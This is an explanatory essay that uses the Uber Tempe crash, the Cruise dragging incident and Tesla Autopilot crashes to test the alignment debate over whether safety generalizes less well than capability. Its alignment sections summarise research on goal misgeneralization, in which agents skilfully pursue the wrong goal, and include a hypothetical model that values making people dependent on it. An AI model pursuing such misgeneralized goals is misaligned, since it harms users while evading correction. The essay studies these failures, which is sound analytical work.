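# Rare driving failures as evidence on whether safety generalizes less well than driving skill

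## How automated cars drive, and the question their rare failures raise

An automated car uses sensors and software to do some or all of the work of a human driver. The idea dates back to about 1925, when the inventor Francis Houdina sent a radio-controlled car through New York traffic (Liu and Feng, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, 2022). Most of the progress has come in the past two decades. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and by August 2026 Waymo's cars had covered 200 million autonomous miles (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

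Automated cars now handle ordinary traffic well, but they still occasionally fail in unusual situations, such as a flooded lane, a truck under tow or a school bus with its stop arm out. These failures bear on a dispute among AI safety researchers over whether a learning system's safe conduct holds up as well as its skill when it meets situations unlike those it was trained on.

People call two different products self-driving cars. A driver assistance system steers and brakes while a human driver must supervise at all times. An automated driving system, or ADS, is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within set conditions, such as a mapped city, with no human driver responsible for watching the road. The engineering body SAE International distinguishes the two by who is driving. Its *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) counts a person who uses lane centering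 together with adaptive cruise control as the driver, even with both feet off the pedals, but does not count a person in a driverless taxi, even in the driver's seat. The distinction affects how engineers diagnose a failure as well as who is to blame. If a driver assistance system runs into a parked vehicle, its designers may say they had left that hazard to the human, but the designers of an ADS cannot say this.

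### From sensors to steering

The textbook automated driving system (ADS) works in a repeating sequence of steps. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene many times a second. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels such as cyclist, van, traffic cone or red light. Prediction software estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds. The planner picks a path and a speed that make progress along the route, keep clear of everything else and obey the traffic rules. Control software converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

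An error at one link passes down to the next, so a planner that works correctly can still steer into trouble if it receives a bad forecast. Researchers have measured how much prediction worsens under distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tuned on and those it meets in use. Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025), in *LongComp*, sorted recorded traffic by what a given road user was doing and by how others were moving around it, then kept some combinations out of training. Prediction error rose by 5.0% on new combinations of familiar contexts and by 14.7% where at least one of the two contexts was wholly new. Changes to the model cut those gaps to 2.8% and 11.5%, so most of the larger gap remained.

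When the system cannot continue normally, it needs a fallback, such as stopping in its lane or pulling over. A driverless car can also request remote assistance, in which a distant human looks at the situation and gives advice while the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, the distant human takes the controls. SAE gave the two functions separate terms in its 2021 revision, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported. Fallback and remote assistance both usually depend on the software detecting that something is wrong, so a car whose software has classified a strange scene as normal will not stop or request help.

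The chain described so far is modular, meaning engineers can inspect and test each program separately. An end-to-end system replaces most of the chain with one neural network that learns to turn sensor data into a driving path. Over the last few years, research has moved toward end-to-end systems and then to models that also use language, as Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) note in *Fail2Drive*.

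The contrast is less clear in commercial systems. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with two components. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data for rapid reactions, and the other is a vision-language model, trained on images and text, for scenes that need interpretation. Waymo (2026) credits the pairing with getting its cars through complex, unusual scenarios. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that this design resembles the way Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their own systems, but Waymo stresses the differences. Its software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems brings risks, because even the best models hallucinate and nobody in a moving car can simply refresh a bad output. That view favors Waymo's own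 design, which includes safety checks on the model's output during the drive, but the worry is fair.

How much an outside investigator can examine after a failure depends on the car's architecture. The logs of a modular system may contain a detection, a forecast and a plan, so the investigator can check which one failed. A single network has fewer intermediate outputs to check, and those can mislead. In one simulated run by Gerstenecker and colleagues, a network correctly marked a vehicle blocking the road while planning to drive on at full speed. The network produced the marking as a side task alongside the plan, so a correct marking does not show that the plan used it.

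### Why rare situations are hard to learn

Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many driving situations that are each rare but together occur regularly in a large fleet. One driver may never see a mattress slide off a roof rack, but a large fleet will repeatedly encounter events that unusual, few of them alike.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, complain that people use the phrase "long-tail challenge" loosely. They argue that the problem arises because dangerous events are rare and a driving scene has an enormous number of variables (weather, road layout, the habits of everyone nearby), not because of the shape of the distribution. They call the resulting problem the curse of rarity and describe it mathematically.

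A neural network learns by small adjustments. At each step the training program takes *n* examples, works out for each one the direction in which the network's parameters should move (the gradient, *Y*), and averages:

estimate = (*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ) / *n*

We can split the examples into normal events and a small set *B* of safety-critical ones. If the normal events' effects on the parameters cancel out on average, everything left to learn comes from *B*. Setting the normal examples' contributions to zero would then leave the expected value of the estimate unchanged and remove much of the noise. Liu and Feng prove that, in this case, the variance of the ordinary estimate is at least 10ʳ times that of the estimate from *B* alone, where *r* = −log₁₀ P(*B*) is the rarity of the critical events. If one example in a million is critical, *r* is 6 and the variance is at least a million times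 larger. Averaging over *n* examples divides the variance by *n*, so matching the lower variance by adding data alone would take at least a million times as many examples.

The proof assumes that normal examples contribute nothing on average and that the size of a gradient does not depend on whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng regard the second assumption as roughly true early in training, and they say that neither has to hold strictly in practice.

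In real safety-critical perception tasks, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the usual remedies for unbalanced data handle ratios below about a thousand to one. The problem gets worse as cars get safer, because they have fewer dangerous moments to learn from. In their earlier preprint, Liu and Feng put the rate for human drivers at about one fatal event per 100 million miles. At that rate, all of Waymo's 200 million miles would include about two fatal events.

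The preprint argues that *B* must contain both crashes and near misses that the car handled safely, because the network needs to learn from success as well as failure. The 2024 paper lists three ways forward: collecting or generating more rare events, building models that generalize and reason better (people learn to drive in under a hundred hours), and preventing dangerous situations from arising.

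None of this implies that safety should suffer more than skill, since rare situations provide few examples for learning either. But there is reason to expect a difference, because keeping to a lane, merging and making progress get feedback on nearly every mile, while a rule about stopped school buses gets feedback only when the car encounters one. If safety requirements turn out to carry over badly to strange situations, a shortage of examples might be the entire explanation.

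### The dispute over capabilities and alignment

Some researchers think a shortage of examples is not the whole explanation. They use "capabilities" to mean what an AI system can do, and "alignment" to mean how well its aims match what its designers wanted. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He expects that some AI system will one day generalize far enough beyond its training to master fields like physics and bioengineering, but that the good behaviour it showed in training will not carry over.

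Soares argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and that those lessons rest on a simple logical structure. A learning system therefore tends to become capable from many starting points. Those capabilities can serve many different goals, however, and no similar tendency leads the system towards the goals its designers want. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, but it did so through appetites rather than an explicit wish for descendants. Once humans became clever enough, they invented condoms, which let them satisfy their sexual appetite without reproducing.

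Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, puts the argument briefly in a passage Byrnes (2025) quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*: when you hold a wrong belief, reality "hits back" at your predictions. A goal that fitted the training cases but goes wrong elsewhere gets no such feedback. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a post from the AI company Goodfire, illustrates the difference with two hypothetical models. One has picked up the false rule that answers to logarithm problems start with a 2. Its code will eventually fail, and it can trace the error. The other has learned to value making people dependent on it. That doesn't make any code fail, and nothing outside the model prompts a correction.

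Small experiments have shown that an agent can keep its skill while pursuing the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which the only reward came from reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralization, as opposed to a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far better at pursuing the coin itself.

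Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent still avoided every obstacle but followed the bot, even though it could observe its score falling. This was goal misgeneralization rather than specification gaming, because the reward had been correct throughout, whereas in specification gaming the designers' own instructions contain the flaw. Their definition also requires that the system was capable of the intended task in the new setting. If it was not, the failure is one of capability, even if the behaviour looks purposeful.

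The distinction has practical consequences, as Ngo and colleagues point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). If a system plans with a model of the world and a separate model of what counts as good, improving the world model should reduce its capability failures. But if the model of what counts as good is biased, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

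Beren Millidge argues the reverse in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He starts from a remark in a paper on training language models that the part that judges outputs usually generalizes better than the part that produces them. Reward models, which do the judging, are often small additions to a large network and fairly easy to train. Checking a proof is easier than finding one. Children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it, and adults find it far easier to criticize outcomes than to achieve them. Millidge adds that a judge in doubt can assume an unfamiliar outcome is bad and will generally do fine, whereas an agent unsure how to act has no similar default. Some recent evidence supports him. In 2026 OpenAI reported that a small amount of training on beneficial traits made a model more truthful and more open to correction,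 and that the gains spread to tests of deception and harmful advice even when the training examples came from a single domain.

The two camps are partly addressing different questions. Millidge's best arguments are about recognizing a bad outcome, while Soares worries about what the system does next. A system might recognize a situation perfectly well and still act wrongly in it. Byrnes, who ends up mostly pessimistic, makes a similar point. He argues that a robust motivation to be helpful could guide an AI through a wide range of new situations, but that it's an open question whether the motivation is that robust.

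### What driving can test

Automated cars drive on public roads, where other people can see what they do. The traffic rules are public, large fleets run into strange situations without anyone staging them, and serious failures can bring investigations and recalls. (A recall here is a formal defect report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and the remedy is usually a software update.) We can therefore ask how well driving skill and safety each carry over to unfamiliar situations. Competence generalization is how well the car still perceives, manoeuvres and makes progress in those situations. Safety generalization is how well it still meets safety requirements, which include avoiding collisions, stopping legally, yielding and keeping out of closed areas.

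Soares is writing about systems far more general than any car, and he says that good answers to moral questions from today's models would not reassure him. A robotaxi with a spotless record presumably would not reassure him either. Cars can test only a weaker and more general claim, that safety requirements carry over less well than the skills trained alongside them.

Even that claim is conceptually difficult, because avoiding crashes is part of driving skill. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) counts crash avoidance as part of what an automated driving system does. A car that hits a wall has driven both badly and unsafely, and it makes little sense to ask whether skill or safety failed first. Langosco and colleagues could separate skill from goal because they worked with reinforcement learning, where a reward function exists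 apart from the game itself. They concede that the separation is difficult in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, as much of a car's software does.

Yudkowsky's remark about reality hitting back suggests a partial way out. Hitting a barrier ends the trip and wrecks the car, so almost any way of training a driver will penalize it. Passing a stopped school bus usually has no physical consequence, and the trip even ends a little sooner. The same goes for entering a closed lane or failing to make way for a fire engine. A car can break such rules and still drive very well in the narrow sense. If Soares's reasoning applies to cars, it should show up much more in these violations than in collisions.

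By Millidge's reasoning, we should instead expect a car in doubt to assume the worst and stop. But stopping can itself create a hazard, as when a driverless car cautiously halts in front of a fire station.

### Four questions for each case

Sorting real failures takes some definitions. The ones below are home-made, an adaptation of Shah and colleagues' conditions to cars, and they come from no regulator or standards body. They rest on four questions:

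1. Did the system register the hazard?
2. Was the rest of the driving intact?
3. Does the system meet the same requirement in the routine version of the situation?
4. Had the designers specified the requirement, and ranked it correctly against the others?

A competence gap is a failure in which the system did not register or understand the situation, or had no suitable manoeuvre, so the answer to the first or second question is no. A specification gap is a failure in which the designers had never given the system the relevant requirement, or had ranked it wrongly against another, so the answer to the fourth question is no. A safety-specific failure requires a yes to all four questions. The system registered the hazard and kept its driving skill, but did not apply a safety requirement that it meets in routine cases. Only this kind of failure supports the view that safety generalizes less well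 than skill. The third question is needed because a car that also ignores the requirement in routine driving has not shown a failure to generalize.

Repairs also provide some evidence. Under Shah and colleagues' provisional definition, a system is capable of a task if a little tuning makes it do the task well. If a small software update permanently fixes a failure, that therefore suggests the system already had the skill or nearly had it. The fix does not show which of the other two kinds of failure occurred, since adding a missing rule is also a small update.

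The answers will often be uncertain. Operators hold most of the logs, and public records are skewed towards events that someone had to report and rarely show how often cars handled the same situation without trouble. Answering the third question requires comparing familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same scene, which is possible in simulators but almost never on real streets.

In a hypothetical case, the warning lights at a railway crossing are out, and a rail worker beside the track is holding up a red flag. A driverless car slows down, steers around the worker and crosses the rails. No train comes. A bystander's video would not be enough to tell what kind of failure this was. If the car's log lists the worker as a pedestrian and contains nothing about the flag, the system failed to recognize the signal, and the failure is a competence gap. If the log lists a person signalling stop,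 there are two other possibilities. The failure is safety-specific if the car has obeyed such signals at hundreds of roadworks and its designers required it to obey them everywhere and gave that rule the right priority. It is a specification gap if the designers wrote the rule for roadworks only, or ranked it below a rule against stopping close to a track, because the car then did what they had told it to do.

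## Two pedestrian crashes: Uber in Tempe, 2018, and Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

In the hypothetical railway case, only the car's log could settle what had gone wrong. Investigators obtained the logs after two real crashes with pedestrians and published much of what they found. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

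### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The main source on the Tempe crash is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with an automated driving system it was still developing. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if something went wrong. The car was on a mapped test loop that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times.

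The software labeled every object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal that came with the label and from the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where the software had already detected it. The goal for a vehicle in a lane, for example, was normally to keep going along that lane.

This design had two weaknesses. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history and treated the object as new. The software also gave some objects no goal. It assumed that anything labelled "other" was standing still. It gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either, though it could still predict a crossing from a person's movement if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian.

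Herzberg was crossing from the left, at night, on a lit road with no crosswalk. The car was in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. This is how the software interpreted her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
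| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car detected her early and never lost sight of her for long. A few consecutive observations under one label might have revealed that she was crossing the road, but the system discarded the earlier observations each time it changed her label.

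The NTSB gives two slightly different explanations of why the software never labelled her a pedestrian. In one passage, it attributes this to the missing crosswalk. In another, it says the system could identify pedestrians anywhere but did not predict that they would cross mid-block. The second explanation fits the rest of the technical description better. If it is right, the mislabelling was an ordinary perception error, perhaps made more likely by the bicycle.

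At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she had moved too far for that to work, and the software detected an emergency, which Uber had defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could take over during that second but got no warning that it had begun. If the danger remained afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to.

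The one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The alert sounded, the safety driver grabbed the wheel, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from NTSB's speeds suggests that removing the one-second delay in braking would alone have changed little. The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. If it had braked throughout that time, with no mechanical lag but with Uber's limit of 5 m/s³ on how fast braking could build up, it would have lost ½ × 5 × *t*² of speed after *t* seconds, or about 3.8 m/s by the time it reached the pedestrian. It would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the looser limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. The four seconds in which the software detected no danger were a larger loss than the delay.

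The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfectly working sensors, but a British test centre got similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. Volvo's standard safety feature would therefore probably have done better than the more ambitious Uber system that replaced it.

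That left the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to spot Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the video from its in-car cameras.

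### What kind of failure Tempe was

In the Tempe crash, Uber's system detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact but did not identify a hazard until 1.2 seconds before. The failure during the 4.4 seconds in between is a competence gap, because the software did not correctly interpret what was in front of it.

A specification gap contributed to the confusion, because Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross mid-block. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators that they met them routinely. Tempe is thus only partly a long-tail case, since it is a little unusual for someone to push a bicycle across a road at night but common for people to cross away from a crosswalk.

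In the last 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had detected that a collision was coming, but a rule set by its designers kept it from braking hard. The rule worked as Uber intended, since Uber had put avoiding false alarms ahead of making a crash less severe and relied on a human to handle the emergency. This was therefore a second specification gap, not a case of skilful driving without safety. Nothing in the record suggests that the car followed a requirement to brake in routine emergencies but not in this one.

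Uber stopped testing the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, accounted for the possibility of jaywalking, and braked in an emergency without the delay, even if braking could only soften the impact. Uber also got Volvo's emergency braking to work alongside its own. When its engineers replayed the crash in simulation with the software of September 2018, the car recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. This shows that the failure was fixable, but it is weaker evidence that the software would recognize other unusual-looking pedestrians, since the engineers had a strong reason to make sure it handled this one.

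Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise's car had no safety driver. The most detailed account of the crash is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with a California regulator, with a technical annex by the engineering firm Exponent. Stanford CIS (2024), the website of a Stanford research centre on law and technology, points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. The redactions cover much of the detail on how the software chose its response, so Exponent's timings are more useful than its judgments about blame.

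At about 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing the road ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. The robotaxi had been tracking her as a pedestrian for about half a minute. She crossed its lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, to the left.

The Nissan hit the woman at about 22 mph without braking, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But when it planned the robotaxi's path, it did not account for a possible collision between them or for where the woman might end up. The robotaxi was traveling at 17.6 mph at that moment and then sped up to 19.1 mph.

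The woman tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof and landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently. It last labelled her correctly about 0.3 seconds before contact. A twentieth of a second later it began to brake and steer right, because it had detected something in the space ahead. The braking came too late to slow the car much, and it struck her at 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

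Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either. That seems right, because people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Exponent adds that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that deadline, which is more time than a computer should need to react.

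Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, discusses this part of the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). One of his lessons is that robotaxis need to recognize and respond to nearby crashes before the consequences reach their own lane.

### The second movement

The robotaxi's left front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her. It stood still for less than a tenth of a second before moving again. If it had stayed there, the crash would still have been serious, but the robotaxi would have borne little blame.

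Cruise's collision software had to classify the crash because different types called for different responses. It used the tracks of nearby objects from just before impact to work out where the car had been hit. The woman was lying almost entirely out of view of the lidar sensors it relied on, with only one raised leg visible, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

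A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The milder response to a side collision was to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the digital map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software rejected the car's position and the car drove on to find a better one.

The car reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath it. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on its left side throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not label or track them. Her body was holding back the car, and one rear wheel began to turn at a different speed from the others. The software classified the mismatch as a vehicle fault and triggered an immediate stop. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after first hitting her.

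The Cruise car stopped because of an apparent wheel problem and never identified the person under it. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, since its programming allowed it to travel up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

Remote staff did not stop the car's second movement either. Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw. Notes from Cruise's own interviews suggest that one remote worker saw the woman flung onto the hood and heard bumps, and that another saw the car already pulling over. The staff had very little time to intervene, because the second movement began within two seconds of the impact and lasted about seven seconds.

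### Why pulling over caused harm

Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback. A car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or delay an ambulance, and robotaxis have drawn many complaints for blocking traffic. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it cannot continue driving. Cruise's documents described one in which the car would be away from active traffic, if possible.

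But the risk of moving depends on what the car has hit. Pulling over to the kerb after a scrape with another vehicle does little damage and clears the road, but if a person is under the car, every foot of movement can injure them further. Pulling over therefore reduces risk after most minor collisions and greatly increases it after a few.

A simple model shows how sure the car needs to be. Let *p* be the chance that someone is under the car or caught on it, *D* the harm done by moving in that case, and *T* the harm done by staying in the lane. Moving is the better choice only if

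*p* × *D* < *T*, or in other words *p* < *T* / *D*.

If dragging a person is, say, a thousand times worse than blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should move only when the chance that someone is under it is below one in a thousand. A best guess that the impact came from the side falls far short of that certainty, especially when the sensors have just lost track of the object. The published parts of Exponent's annex describe the software choosing its response from an estimated point of impact, but they don't describe any check on whether a person could be underneath.

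Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking into it. Koopman argues that overly aggressive automation after the collision made a bad situation worse and, more broadly, that a strategy of seeking a minimal risk condition is inadequate in complicated situations.

### The recall and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

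The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until its cars could better detect pedestrians underneath them or just beyond their immediate surroundings. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

Outsiders could easily have missed the dragging. Cruise's press team told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, and kept saying so after senior managers knew this was false. In meetings with regulators, staff tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections disrupted some of the showings. Quinn Emanuel blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but found no proof of intent to deceive. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report on the crash. Early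 public accounts can therefore mislead anyone who relies on them to sort failures. Based on Cruise's first account, the crash would have counted as a collision that almost nobody could have avoided.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days later. In November it filed a recall. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* describes the defect as a collision response in which the car may try to pull over when it should stay where it is. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driving software and estimates that all of them had the defect. Autonomous Vehicle International reported Cruise's announcement that it had written an update to correct the defect and installed it in its supervised test cars.

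The recall addressed what the car does after a collision, but not its earlier failure to predict that a person hit in the next lane might land in front of it.

Cruise estimated that without the update a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. The company had driven a little over 5 million miles by then. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance was between about 5% and 40%, so Cruise was somewhat unlucky, but not extremely so. Crashes this rare would also make the repair hard to confirm on the road, because even at the higher crash rate, 10 million miles without a repeat would be only weak evidence that it had worked.

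Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that by January 2024 Vogt had resigned and Cruise had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. Cruise restarted supervised driving on 14 May 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). It had still not resumed driverless service that December, when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved the work into driver assistance.

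### A precaution misapplied, or a scene misread

The dragging looks at first like good evidence that safety generalizes badly. Pulling over was a safety behaviour, and the car did it with its driving skills largely intact, in an unfamiliar situation where it was the worst thing to do. Langosco and colleagues' video-game agent similarly dodged every obstacle on its way to the wrong end of the level. Safety didn't require a difficult manoeuvre either, since the car had already stopped and only had to stay where it was.

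The four questions point to a different diagnosis for the dragging, a competence gap. The system registered a collision but did not register that a person was under the car. Exponent's finding about the cause implies that the car would have made an emergency stop if the software had placed the woman in front of it. The system had a requirement to stay put but did not recognize that it applied.

The comparison with the video-game agent is also flawed. That agent had learned the wrong goal in training, whereas Cruise's car followed the protocol its engineers had written for a side collision. The error was that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision.

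Cruise's collision-response protocol was also flawed, apart from the perception error. When the software chose its response to a collision, it treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user, the industry's term for pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users. Its failure to keep labelling the woman a pedestrian therefore made no difference at this stage. The software misjudged what had happened but still registered a collision with a vulnerable road user, and the protocol allowed the car to drive on anyway. A rule that the car must not move after such a collision until someone has checked would have protected her despite the perception error. The lack of that rule is a specification gap, which was probably easier to fix than the perception error.

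We can't say whether Cruise's cars routinely stayed put after hitting a pedestrian, because they had hardly ever hit one. Cruise described this crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. We therefore can't show that the car failed to generalize safe behavior from routine cases to this one.

The Cruise crash is relevant to Beren Millidge's argument that an uncertain system can fall back on assuming the worst. The car had hit something, lost track of it and briefly detected a pair of legs, but the software did not treat its own conclusion as uncertain, so it did not switch to a cautious default. Uber's car had a similar problem. Its software repeatedly reclassified Herzberg within a few seconds, a sign that it could not identify her reliably, but the car held its speed because each new classification, taken alone, put her outside its path.

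## Tesla Autopilot and parked emergency vehicles

Tesla's driver assistance system, Autopilot, depends on the car's owner to brake when the software fails, whereas Uber's test car in Tempe depended on a paid safety driver. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Between 2018 and early 2022, Teslas using these features repeatedly ran into police cars, fire engines and road-maintenance trucks that had stopped on American highways.

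When Teslas on Autopilot have hit parked emergency vehicles, the evidence mostly points to trouble detecting hazards in the car's path, and in each crash a human supervisor also failed to step in. The crashes are therefore weaker support than they seem for the claim that skill generalizes better than safety, even when a car followed traffic smoothly for hours before hitting a fire engine with flashing lights.

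### The investigation, 2021 to 2024

NHTSA opened its investigation on 13 August 2021. The agency's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists 11 crashes since January 2018, which injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes that responders had marked with vehicle lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board.

By June 2022 the list had grown to 16 crashes, including some into trucks that carry a cushion to protect road crews. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that, where video existed, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact. Most of the cars gave a forward collision warning, but only immediately before they hit. Automatic emergency braking came on in about half of the crashes. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact.

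In the 11 crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data, none of the drivers took evasive action between 2 and 5 seconds before impact. Yet all of them had their hands on the wheel, which was how Autopilot checked that they were paying attention. Nine of the 11 got no reminder to pay attention until the last minute before impact, and four of those nine got none at all. A driver could evidently satisfy the check without watching the road.

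The investigation then widened to 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them like this:

| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
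| Tesla was using Full Self-Driving Beta | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's broader driver assistance system, which also handles city streets. NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the first three rows of the table.

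In 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least 10 seconds in 19 crashes, 5 to 10 seconds in 40, 2 to 5 seconds in 42 and under 2 seconds in eight. A car doing 65 mph covers about 145 metres in 5 seconds. A driver who took 2.5 seconds to react and then braked hard, at 7 m/s², would stop in about 133 metres, so at that speed an attentive driver could have stopped in time in more than half of these crashes. But in 82% of the 135 crashes with suitable data, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

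### Why stopped vehicles are hard to detect

Part of the difficulty comes from radar, which most earlier Teslas had. A radar measures how quickly the distance to an object is shrinking. For a moving vehicle ahead, that rate is the difference between the two vehicles' speeds. For anything stationary, it is the car's own speed, so a parked fire engine gives the same reading as a road sign, a bridge or a metal plate in the road. Many car radars also measure height poorly, so they cannot easily tell a truck in the lane from a sign above it.

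A car that braked for all these reflections would be unusable, so designers commonly filter out stationary ones or give them little weight at highway speeds. They can make an exception for a vehicle the radar has already tracked in motion. Cruise control can therefore stop smoothly behind a queue that forms ahead of it, yet fail to brake for a fire engine that was already parked when it came within radar range.

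The filter protects against the opposite error, braking when nothing is in the way. NHTSA separately investigated complaints that Teslas were suddenly slowing like this at speed, and closed the case partly because the demonstrated hazard was low. Uber had earlier faced the same trade-off when it chose to delay emergency braking for a second.

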